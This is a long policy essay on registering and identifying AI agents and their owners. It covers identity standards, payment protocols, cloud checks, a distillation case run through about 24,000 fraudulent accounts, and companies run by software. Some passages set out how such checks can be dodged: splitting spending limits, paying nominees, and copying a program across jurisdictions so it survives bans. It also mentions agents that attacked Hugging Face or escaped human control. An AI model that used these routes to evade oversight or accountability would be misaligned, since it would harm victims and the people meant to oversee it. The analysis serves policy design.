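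The US standards agency NIST has a narrower aim. Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper that NIST published in February 2026, asks how organisations should identify and control agents that use their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Its questions also cover auditing and "non-repudiation", which means ensuring that nobody can later deny having taken an action. NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a demonstration project, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October the agency published design principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Standards like these could help a firm work out which of its own agents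 did something, but an outsider would not learn from them whose agent it was unless the firm chose to share that.

### A firm with 50,000 new subagents a day

Suppose Kestrel Supplies runs 1,000 purchasing agents. Each starts 50 subagents a day to compare prices and place orders, and each subagent lasts about five minutes.

If the law required an entry for every instance, Kestrel would file 50,000 new entries a day, or 18.25 million a year. FinCEN received about 15 million reports in total from American companies before it exempted them. Computers could easily handle Kestrel's volume, which is less than one entry a second. Checking the entries is harder, because at one minute each it would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. Without those people, the register would contain only unverified reports from Kestrel's own software about its subagents.

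The alternative is to record one checked entry for Kestrel and use signed credentials. The subagents could share their parent agent's key, as in the Chinese system, or each could have its own.

Suppose a subagent of agent 417 gets into a supplier's ordering system at 10:14 one morning and cancels 300 deliveries to other customers. The supplier has kept whatever identification the subagent showed.

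| | Entry for every instance | One entry, shared key | One entry, separate credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| New register entries a day | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Who the trace finds | Kestrel, agent 417 and the subagent | Kestrel and agent 417's group of up to 51 | Kestrel, agent 417 and the subagent |
| Also on record | When the subagent started and stopped | What agent 417 was allowed to do | What the subagent was allowed to do |
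| What is missing | What the subagent was allowed to do, unless the entry includes it | Which member of the group acted | How many other subagents were running |

Under all three designs, the supplier can find Kestrel, which is the party that can pay. The shared key matters more to Kestrel, which wants to know what went wrong. If agent 417 spreads its subagents through the day, usually no more than one will be running at 10:14, so the time may be enough to identify it. But if the agent started all 50 at 10:12, Kestrel can identify the subagent only from its own logs.

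The one real advantage of the list of instances is that it gives the authorities a record of events that Kestrel can't delete and lets them search it for patterns, as Global Witness did when it noticed the business centre in Leeds. An agent that normally starts two subagents an hour would stand out if it suddenly started 3,000. Signed credentials leave a record only with the businesses that received them, and some of those businesses will throw it away.

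Kestrel could provide much of that benefit with one entry a day. It would keep the full log and send the registry a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the log. Altering any line of the log would change the code. If the supplier later sued, a court could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the log since that day. The fingerprint would not reveal a subagent that Kestrel had never logged.

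None of the designs would help if the subagent had shown no identification and the supplier had let it in anyway. Under a negligence rule, a court would need to know whether Kestrel gave careless instructions or an attacker hijacked the subagent, and the designs would not establish that. They also would not reveal that Kestrel was a front. But one checked entry with separate credentials gives the supplier nearly everything that 18 million entries would, and the registry has only one identity to check properly.

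### Privacy and surveillance

Company registers record what people own, while records of agents could show what people buy, read and ask about, and whom they contact. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could use IDs to track agents across services, as they use cookies to track people across websites. A company or political campaign that recognised someone's long-lived assistant could try to influence its recommendations. Businesses might also rank users and unfairly refuse to serve some of them. If a provider keeps a database that links IDs to accounts, hackers could steal it or a government could demand it.

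*Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that an identity can be linked to an agent without being published. The workshop design uses "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers", where "pairwise" usually means that each business sees a different identifier for the same party, so two shops can't combine their records by matching identifiers. A business could ignore identity for a trivial purchase, confirm that an identifier exists for a larger one, or ask for parts of the agent's profile before a large transfer. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and disclose them only through legal process after an agent had caused harm.

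China's system hides the principal's name from businesses but gives each agent one public address that it uses everywhere. Services that pooled their records could therefore reconstruct what an agent had done, and details such as one family's dental appointments might reveal its owner.

Anonymity also makes it harder to exclude people who misbehave. He and colleagues admit that if a platform bans an agent, its owner can link another agent and return. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents at once, but only at a government agency's formal request. If all of a person's agents had to show the platform the same permanent identifier, as in Friedman and Resnick's proposal, the platform could ban that person on its own.

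A victim, however, needs to know whom to sue, and in China's system someone defrauded by an agent can find out who is responsible only by triggering an official trace. He et al. defend this restriction as necessary to keep names away from businesses that would exploit them. But someone who loses $50 may never recover it, since few people would go to court over that amount. A registry could forward complaints to the principal without revealing a name, which would work if the principal was careless but probably not if they were a crook.

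Splitting the records between two agencies protects people against a dishonest official or a hacker who gets into one of them, but not against the state, which controls both. He and colleagues acknowledge this. No technical barrier stops a government from tracing someone by ordering both agencies to cooperate. The system doesn't notify the person traced, and no single body can audit a whole trace, because that would require access to both agencies' records. SIC can also see all of one person's agents together, under a number that the ministry can match to a name.

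They suggest choosing a design based on whom users have more reason to fear. The state can hold the link if the main threat comes from businesses. If it comes from the state, users should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, as with the EU's digital identity wallet, although a user with something to hide may then reveal nothing. A system could also require several parties to combine their cryptographic keys before anyone can trace an agent. That would make improper traces much harder, but the government would probably appoint the parties. Where courts can't restrain the tracing authority, He and colleagues say nobody should build a system like theirs. They decline to say whether China passes that test.

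### The burden on small users

If an owner's identity check takes 15 minutes, Kestrel spends less than a second per agent because it has 1,000 of them, while a student with one agent spends the full 15 minutes. The CTA had a similar imbalance, since it exempted large operating companies but required the café with four employees to file.

People who run open-weight models on their own computers have no provider to issue IDs for their agents. If services required IDs, these users would have to give up those services or move to a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. Such a service could issue IDs to self-run agents just as cheaply. But Let's Encrypt only verifies that an applicant controls a website, while an ownership register would have to verify a person's identity, which is slower.

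Requiring identification only for consequential actions would reduce the burden. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would ask more of agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or make biological materials. Chan and colleagues likewise single out large payments and contact with humans. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. The student's agent could then look up train times without identifying itself, while Kestrel's agents would have to identify themselves before placing an order.

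## Who could refuse service to an unregistered agent?

Kestrel's agents will identify themselves before placing an order only if suppliers turn away agents that don't. Similarly, company owners mostly give their names because they want something, such as a bank account or a certificate of incorporation, from a business or office that has to ask. American formation agents did not have to ask, and many never did. Britain's register of overseas landowners is probably effective partly because the Land Registry turns away unregistered buyers. An agent register would need gatekeepers like these to be effective. China's identity system for agents is still voluntary, so a Chinese shop can legally serve an agent that has never joined.

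A refusal also has to be hard to get around. Suppose 95% of the businesses in some trade check an agent's registration. A customer who tries them at random will need 20 attempts on average to find one that doesn't. Findley and colleagues' fictitious customers had to approach about 25 firms in a tax haven to find a careless one. That would take a human days of correspondence, but an agent could try 20 websites in a minute. The most useful gatekeepers are therefore those a customer can't replace. The Land Registry is one, because only it can give a buyer legal title to a house in London. A firm that rents out chips is easier to replace, because many others do the same.

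### What each gatekeeper can see

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it could refuse | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, outputs, account and payment details | Use of the model | Users of downloadable models; customers of resellers |
| Cloud or chip-rental firm | The customer, the bill and the amount of computing | Computers | People with their own hardware; agents that need little computing |
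| Bank or payment network | Payer, payee and amount | The payment | Agents that pay as if they were their user; cryptocurrency |
| Website | Internet address, behaviour, any credential shown | Pages, accounts and orders | Agents that work through their user's browser |
| Company registry | The people named in the application | Incorporation | Nominees; agents that need no company |

The model provider is best placed to see what an agent is doing and to stop it. An agent needs the model to produce each step, so the provider can cut it off partway through a task. But a provider may not notice the evidence it has. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

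A cloud firm knows who pays for a machine but usually does not look at what the customer runs on it, and most customers would object if it did. Many agents also need little from a cloud firm, because if the model runs on the model provider's computers, the rest of the agent can run on a laptop.

Websites deal with agents directly. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. A shop has little reason to turn these agents away, because an agent with a payment card can buy from another shop instead.

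Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* suggests changing that incentive by making businesses liable for the conduct of unregistered agents they deal with. This would be harsh on a bookshop that sold an agent a $20 novel and was then liable for the agent's next fraud. Many small sites would probably block all agents to be safe. If businesses were liable only when they knew an agent was unregistered, they would have a reason not to check. A fairer version would protect any business that had run a standard check, but the check would have to be cheap enough for a $20 sale.

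A company registry cannot tell whether a person or an agent filled in its form, but it can require a verified human, as Companies House now does for directors. Delaware does not ask who a company's owners are. These rules matter for agents because an agent's register entry may name a company as its principal.

### Paying by agent

Card payments already carry limited identity information, because the bank that issued the card had to check its customer. Payment companies have also added ways to identify the agent. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its request to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. The signature works only for that site and soon expires, so a thief cannot reuse it elsewhere. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents before they can pay and gives them tokens that replace the user's card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol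 lets a user who will be away sign a mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. A separate record shows the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

These schemes work well for establishing whether a cardholder approved a purchase, but less well for identifying who is behind the cardholder. Hadfield and colleagues object that such protocols mostly standardise how agents carry out transactions and do not limit how much money an agent can accumulate. They consider restricting the kinds of payment agents may make and creating procedures to freeze accounts linked to agents that have escaped human control.

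Payment networks are well placed to enforce rules like these, because a shop that wants to take cards has few networks to choose from. But an agent that types its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page looks like the user. The bank will then treat the cardholder as the buyer, which is correct unless someone has stolen or rented the card.

### Customer checks on computing power

Pearson would start with computing power, since no agent can run without it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department similarly proposed the first detailed customer checks for American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. These companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. According to Simpson Thacher (2024), they would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks,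 and the department could have banned or restricted service to particular countries or people.

Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes that the proposal covered free trials, which would otherwise have been an easy way around it. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, points out that it also covered proxy services, content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors) and services that look up web addresses. Such businesses can have many customers who pay little or nothing, so even a short identity check could cost more than a customer is worth.

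The department had still not finalised the proposal by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a much milder bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This suggests that no general duty to report had come into force, since the bill would only permit such reports.

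The bill's sponsors worried about Chinese companies renting chips they could not lawfully buy. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had taken the view that providing computing over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent its American chips to a company in Shanghai without breaking US export rules.

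The department narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This requirement came three months after the Treasury permanently excused American companies from reporting their owners.

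The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster explains that the total counts computing at one data centre or across several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a single system. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

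Adding up the computing at each data centre stops Chinese-owned customers from avoiding the licence rule by splitting their rentals within one centre. If ten of them each rent 2 million units there, the total is 20 million and the supplier needs a licence, even though each customer is far below the threshold. But the centre has to know that they are Chinese-owned. A customer could also avoid the rule by renting 10 million units from each of six unlinked centres, for a total of 60 million. Such scattered chips would be awkward for training one large model but not for running agents, because copies of an agent can work in different buildings.

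The threshold is far too high to identify the people who run agents. A server with eight H100s reaches only about 1% of it and can run many agents at once. The abandoned 2024 approach would have come closer by checking foreign customers of any size, but it would not have identified American customers.

### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

Model providers already try to refuse some customers, but a determined customer can get past them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, nevertheless had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says the companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation,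 which its terms forbid competitors to use on Claude.

The three companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The resellers acted much like nominees, since Anthropic could see the account holder but not the customer behind it.

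The 24,000 accounts made sixteen million exchanges, or about 670 each. If Anthropic had limited each account to 1,000 exchanges over the whole campaign, the average account would have stayed within the limit. New accounts may also have been cheap, since 24,000 would cost $6,240 at the average US price in the Cambridge study for getting past a text-message check. If each account had needed a different real person, at $200 a person, the cost would have been $4.8 million. The companies would then probably have used fewer, busier accounts, which are easier to spot.

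Anthropic caught them by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So identity checks at sign-up failed, and comparing behaviour worked only after a great many exchanges.

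Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in its accusation being believed. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of copying several American companies' models.

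In their joint advisory on this copying, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". Some intermediaries automatically obscure details that would identify a user. The accused companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used software that switched to another route whenever a provider blocked one.

The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread across five companies may look modest to each of them. A bill introduced in October 2026 would have NIST develop guidance on these attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).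 The guidance would help providers that want to find such customers, but it would not require resellers to identify them.

### Adding up one principal's agents

The obvious remedy for splitting is to apply a limit to all of a principal's agents together, just as the 50 Percent Rule adds up the stakes of blocked owners. Suppose a country requires human review before AI agents spend more than $10,000 a month, and somebody wants their agents to spend $2 million without it. The table shows how they could split the spending and what that would cost, depending on what the limit applies to.

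| Limit applies to each | What the spender needs | Cost of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 200 agents | Practically nothing |
| Account | 199 more accounts, at $0.26 each | $52 |
| Person or company | 199 Delaware LLCs, at $110 each | $21,890 |
| Human owner | 199 front persons, at $200 each | $39,800 |

A limit per agent is useless here. A limit per human holds a spender who acts alone to $10,000 in total, however many agents or companies they use. The spender can get around this limit by paying front persons. Each one costs $200 and allows another $10,000 of spending, which adds 2% to the spender's costs. Cutting the limit to $1,000 would raise that to 20%, but it would also send many more honest users for review.

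Front persons could also expose the scheme or keep the money. If each of the 199 independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that none of them did would be 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 14%. An owner can trust a cousin with one account, but recruiting 199 reliable strangers is hard, even if running the agents costs almost nothing. These problems are minor for a person who needs only one extra $10,000.

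The difference between the last two rows of the table depends on company ownership records. If the authority cannot find out who owns an LLC, it will have to give each LLC its own limit, and the spender will take the cheaper route. The authority would also need a rule on partial ownership, or people would hold 49% of each company and control it by private agreement. FinCEN's register might have helped before FinCEN exempted American companies, although a false filing would have defeated it.

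A $10,000 limit would be too low for a large honest firm such as Kestrel, whose 1,000 purchasing agents would use it up almost at once. A sensible authority would check the firm and then set it a higher limit, much as a bank gives a business more credit than it gives a student.

Somebody also has to add up each principal's spending across model providers. A principal who uses five providers could get five limits, or $50,000 in total, unless the providers share records. The pairwise identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues favour, which differ from one provider to the next, would prevent that sharing. The registry could keep the total instead, since it has a record of which identifiers belong to the same principal. One office would then know how much everybody's agents spend, and also with whom, unless providers reported only amounts.

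### Agents outside the system

Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer doesn't need a model provider or a cloud company, and the developer cannot withdraw the model once people have copied it. Checks on chip sales might identify someone building a data centre, but a good gaming computer can run a small model, and governments are unlikely to license gaming computers.

Cryptocurrency similarly lets agents avoid banks and card networks. Hadfield and colleagues consider it especially dangerous because it has no identity checks of its own and nobody can reverse a payment. They think extending customer checks across the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to do evenly. FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect more identifying information on cross-border payments and extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular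 Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies could instead train agents not to use cryptocurrency without explicit human instructions. This could restrain an agent that starts gathering money unprompted, but not a principal who gives the instruction or retrains a downloaded model to ignore the rule.

Pearson replies that money outside the banking system is of limited use. Even an agent with a secret currency needs chips, electricity and human labour, and people mostly sell those for ordinary money. The authorities could therefore check identity when the agent exchanges its currency for ordinary money. Pearson concedes that the agent might pay a person to open an account for it, so front people would still be a problem.

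Some countries will not take part. Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist whom Pearson quotes, would apply a maritime rule and treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality. Any compliant business could then refuse to serve it. But ships in the shadow fleet seldom need to sail without a flag, because some countries will register almost any ship. A country could also sell registrations to agents without checking anyone, and businesses elsewhere would have to decide which countries' registrations to accept.

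Governments can put pressure on such countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. Years of pressure from richer countries seem to have made formation agents in tax havens more careful. Pressure works best on small countries that depend on foreign business, and less well on a country that makes its own chips and models.

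Pearson admits that these checks would mostly catch agents that were already law-abiding, but thinks they would still be worthwhile because each business that joins makes it more expensive to operate unregistered. For fraud, this is a good argument. A swindler has to get money out of victims' bank accounts, and a higher cost of replacing accounts makes small frauds unprofitable even if large ones continue. The argument is weaker where suppliers are interchangeable, since the swindler needs only one that doesn't check. Very strict rules could also push honest users towards suppliers that don't check, giving swindlers more customers to hide among.

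Refusing service to unregistered agents helps victims of sabotage least. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not ask it for a service, so it could not have stopped them by refusing one.

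## Can an AI agent already run an ordinary company, and who then owns it?

If a shop traces an agent to a company, an ownership register should identify the human behind the company. But the agent might be the one running it. The agent cannot own shares, because the law treats software as property. Some legal scholars argue that it doesn't need shares to run the company, since American law already lets a founder write a company's rules so that it does whatever a program decides.

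### A company without members

An American LLC has members instead of shareholders, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to hand one over to software:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
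3. The founder transfers the program, and any machine that it depends on, to the company.
4. The founder resigns as a member.

The company remains a legal person. The program is still property, but it now belongs to the company it directs. The program need not be clever. Bayern writes in *Business Law Beyond Business* that even a dog could control a company if the operating agreement named conditions that the dog could trigger.

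The founder's resignation is the disputed step. Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic, expects courts to reject a company without members as absurd. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override the rest of a statute, and that New York's also describes situations in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member. Virginia lets an LLC start with no members and sets no default deadline for finding a new one. Under a model law that several states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved company still exists while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years.

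These statutes support a temporary gap better than a permanent one. They allow for shelf companies waiting for a buyer, and legislators may have meant to allow only a short wait.

Bayern also offers two ways to avoid the problem. The founder can form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and leave both. This is John's circular arrangement with a program in John's place. Alternatively, the company can have members who can never gather enough votes to make a decision. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join a company whose agreement requires 990 votes for any decision. If 20 of them promise always to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes.

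A court that objected would also have to decide how to treat the company's past business. In another of Bayern's examples, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Dissolving the company would not settle whether the seller should get the house back, and the neighbours may have no right to sue. Only one state has to allow the method, because other states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

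### Copies that outlast a ban

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that an LLC can last without members but thinks the pair of LLCs would work. To test what Delaware would accept, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding certificate says that it has no board of directors and that BA 230 LLC manages it instead. Delaware accepted the certificate, and later an annual report that named no director. The registry therefore did not insist on a human manager, but LoPucki was behind the filings himself, so they do not show whether a court would uphold a company run by software.

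LoPucki calls a company under the sole control of software an "algorithmic entity", and he expects such companies to be most successful in crime. A program can extort ransoms in bitcoin without a company, but it needs an identity to lease an office or put the money in a bank. A company would give it a genuine identity, which is safer than a false human one that might be exposed at any time.

Bayern sees little extra danger, because a program can already do almost all of this with one willing human helper. LoPucki replies that the helper is a weakness, since police can threaten a helper with prison and a helper may refuse to hurt people. A program can also copy itself to run the same business through companies in ten countries, while a person must either recruit ten people or control all ten companies personally, which gives a court a reason to treat the companies as one.

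Copies would help such a business survive a ban. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities, so if a program has a company in each, one company would survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one company survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But governments often act together, and if all ten made a single joint decision, the chance would be 10%.

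A company can also leave before a ban takes effect by merging with a foreign company, converting into one or selling its assets to one. LoPucki compared the rules in eight jurisdictions as they stood when he wrote.

| Type of company | Humans it needed | Could it move to another country's law? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Yes |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | None | Yes, by selling its assets |
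| UK company | One director | Yes |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | No |
| German GmbH | One director | Yes |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | No |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Yes, in two steps |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | Yes |

### Where the law asks for a human

All eight jurisdictions required a company to have an owner from the start, but the owner could be another company. Six also required at least one human in an official role. LoPucki thinks that most of these roles would not stop a program from running the company. If the program controlled the company that owned the shares, it could hire a nominee director, give the director instructions, and replace any director who refused to follow them. The busiest nominee directors have each held more than 4,000 directorships. LoPucki makes exceptions for China, where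 the supervisor serves a fixed three-year term, and Switzerland, where managing directors cannot give up overall management.

A human director is still useful because the authorities have somebody to question and punish. Britain now also requires directors to prove their identity. A nominee director who knowingly follows a program's instructions takes a serious risk in return for a small fee.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC. She attributed this to the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. LoPucki describes one such requirement for corporations, which must give their registered agent the name of a human contact. But that contact can be a hired nominee who doesn't know who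 is in charge.

Her remark was about starting a company, not running one. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, John Nay and others argued that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge (recalled in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026). Delaware is now proposing a new type of company for that purpose.

### What Manfred did

In spring 2026 a project called ClawBank said that its agent, Manfred, had formed a company for itself. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes the developer, Justice Conder, as saying that no agent had done this before, to the company's knowledge. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred filled in the US tax authority's online form and received an employer identification number within seconds. It then opened an insured bank account in its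 LLC's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. It was due to start trading by the end of May.

ClawBank's claim is about who did the paperwork, not who owns or controls the company. The tax form has to name a "responsible party", who must normally be a human, and the bank required identification. Conder had built ClawBank through an Ohio firm, Fraction Software. Manfred therefore seems to have done the work of a formation agent, probably using a human's details.

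Meow, a company that offers business accounts, sells a similar service more openly. Its *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) describes an agent that guides its user through forming an LLC, opening an account, issuing a card and sending a first invoice, all in one conversation. The user remains in charge, so a truthfully completed ownership register could easily list a person.

The scale that Meow encourages is more worrying. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, argues that firms should give each working agent its own company, now that forming one takes fifteen minutes. This might shield a firm from its creditors, which copying agents alone does not do. Kestrel could form 1,000 Delaware LLCs for $110,000 and keep them for $400,000 a year in tax. A supplier harmed by one purchasing agent might then find that the agent's company had almost no assets, and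 would face the same difficulties John Walkovszky faced with Carlton's taxis.

### Whom would a register name?

Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network distinguishes four ways AI might be involved in a company. The last column of the table shows the result of the usual test, which is to identify the human in control.

| What happens | Who controls the company | Whom the test would find |
|---|---|---|
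| A human uses AI to forge identities and registers a company under them | The human | The human, if somebody spots the forgery |
| A human uses AI to form companies automatically | The human | The human |
| A human forms a company and leaves AI to run it | The AI, day to day | The founder, if they can still dismiss the AI |
| AI forms a company and runs it | The AI | Perhaps nobody |

Knobel compares a forged identity to a nominee. A forged identity may be harder to deal with because there is no real person to confess, as nominees usually do when the police arrive, according to the World Bank's study of corruption cases. Forming companies automatically would mostly add to the supply of shelf companies, which he thinks governments should regulate anyway.

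Knobel argues that someone who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls it, because the program only follows their rules. But generative AI running a company makes choices that even its developers cannot always predict. A founder with no technical knowledge who merely pays for the service has no real influence over those choices, he argues, so a test of control would not identify them.

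A founder who is still an LLC's only member keeps control of it even when an AI agent manages it. Bayern points out that the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits. Someone who can dismiss a manager has control even if they never use that power, and both British and American ownership rules count the power to appoint most of a company's directors as a form of control.

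The beneficial ownership test can't identify anyone once the founder has left, or if no human ever had a stake. Knobel imagines someone who tells an open-source AI to make money, and the AI then decides by itself to set up companies. That person may own no part of them and may not know that they exist. The usual fallback rules would add little. An EU company would report its senior managers instead, but these might be a single nominee. A British company would declare that it had no owner to report, which might be true.

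### Following the benefits

Knobel would therefore also count as a beneficial owner anyone who benefits from a company, especially financially. Colombia's definition already includes the right to receive dividends. People who set an agent to make money presumably want the money, so tracing the payments should identify them even if they have given up their shares. Knobel suggests the law could then hold them liable for harm the company does.

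Registries would need more than a passport number to apply this test. Knobel says they may need details of a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. Those details change constantly, whereas shareholders change only occasionally, and a company can report such a change within a few weeks.

Suppose a company with no members sells phone cases and takes in $100,000 a year. It pays $60,000 to suppliers, $25,000 to a woman who packs the orders, and $15,000 to Oscar, who launched it, for "consulting". If the register lists everyone who gains from the company, it will include the packer as well as Oscar. If it leaves out payments for work, it will miss Oscar unless somebody checks whether he did any consulting. If the company spends the $15,000 on more computing power instead, there may be no beneficiary to list.

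Some benefits never pass through a bank account. LoPucki suggests that a creator could use an algorithmic entity to promote their products, harass their opponents or manipulate share prices. The creator might want to cause terror, or might be curious. Other people benefit from a company without having any influence over it. Bayern describes a company whose software awards grants to people who produce computer-verifiable mathematical proofs. It would be unfair to make the winners pay for the company's mistakes.

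The test is most promising for fraud, where the money usually has to reach somebody. It would have helped little after the attack on Hugging Face, which made no money for anyone.

### At least one verified human

Knobel proposes a simpler rule in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). He imagines an agent that someone has asked to design the most appealing shoe. It decides to sell the shoes to find out whether people like them, and forms a company to do so. Britain's company registration form requires the name and address of each initial shareholder. The agent has neither, but it could invent both and fabricate a picture of a passport. In Estonia, it could form the company online in under two hours.

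Knobel would require every company to have at least one verified human, who would be liable if nobody else was responsible. That person might have to live in the country and prove their identity at a police station or a bank. Officials would repeat the check whenever the company changed hands, because otherwise an agent could buy a shelf company. Knobel would also suspend remote company formation until there is a reliable way to tell real videos from fake ones.

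His rule would block Bayern's method when the founder resigns, but only if the registry was told of the resignation. Operating agreements are private, and Delaware does not record who an LLC's members are. An agent could also pay a human to act as its nominee. Making that person liable should raise the price, though it would do less to deter someone with nothing to lose. Bayern, who is much less worried about companies run by software, also suggests that public records track human nominees and that lawmakers reconsider their liability.

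LoPucki thinks that beneficial ownership rules are probably the best way to detect algorithmic entities. A company run by software would have to admit it or name a false owner, and investigators could then check whether the supposed owner was plausible. But he warns that the rules will not work until nearly every jurisdiction adopts them, because a company can move to one that hasn't. He also doubted that the United States would act, citing a forecast that gave an earlier bill a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act a few years later, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies, so a Delaware LLC run by software would not have to name anybody to FinCEN.

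### Software that nobody claims

An agent may also operate without a company or a traceable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails subscribers and takes payments. It would keep running even if the record of its owner were lost. Some owners might hide deliberately. A tax-filing service with a hidden owner could avoid tax on its own income and undercut competitors that paid.

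Fagan would apply old rules of property law. The originator should generally own an agent that can be traced to them, and an agent that can't be traced should go to whoever takes control of it first. That would be the server's owner if the agent is on a private server, or the first person to get past its encryption and take custody if it is in a commercial data centre. If an agent is not worth the trouble of capturing, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

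This would give an abandoned agent a new owner who could pay tax and supervise it, but a victim of past harm needs the old owner. If the finder took over liability for that harm, few people would claim a dangerous agent. If the finder did not, an owner could abandon an agent after an accident and have a friend claim it. Capturing one copy would also leave any others running.

Pearson uses the word "untethered" for agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or organisation. Some people release such agents deliberately. Other agents may outlive their owners, belong to somebody in a country such as North Korea, or sit behind a shell company with no money. A long enough chain of subagents may also hide who started it. An accurate ownership register would help with the shell company by naming the person behind it. It would do little about an owner who was dead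 or in North Korea, because a victim who knew the owner's name might still have nobody to sue.

Even when a register names the right user, it may be unclear how much that user should pay. Pearson's example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run on their own machine. Its default instructions begin "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Thousands of people have set it up in much the same way, and Pearson asks whether luck alone should decide which of them is liable. Compulsory insurance would make luck matter less. If 10,000 users had equally risky agents that together did $1 million of damage a year, each could pay about $100 plus the insurer's costs, though the insurer would still need to know who the users were.

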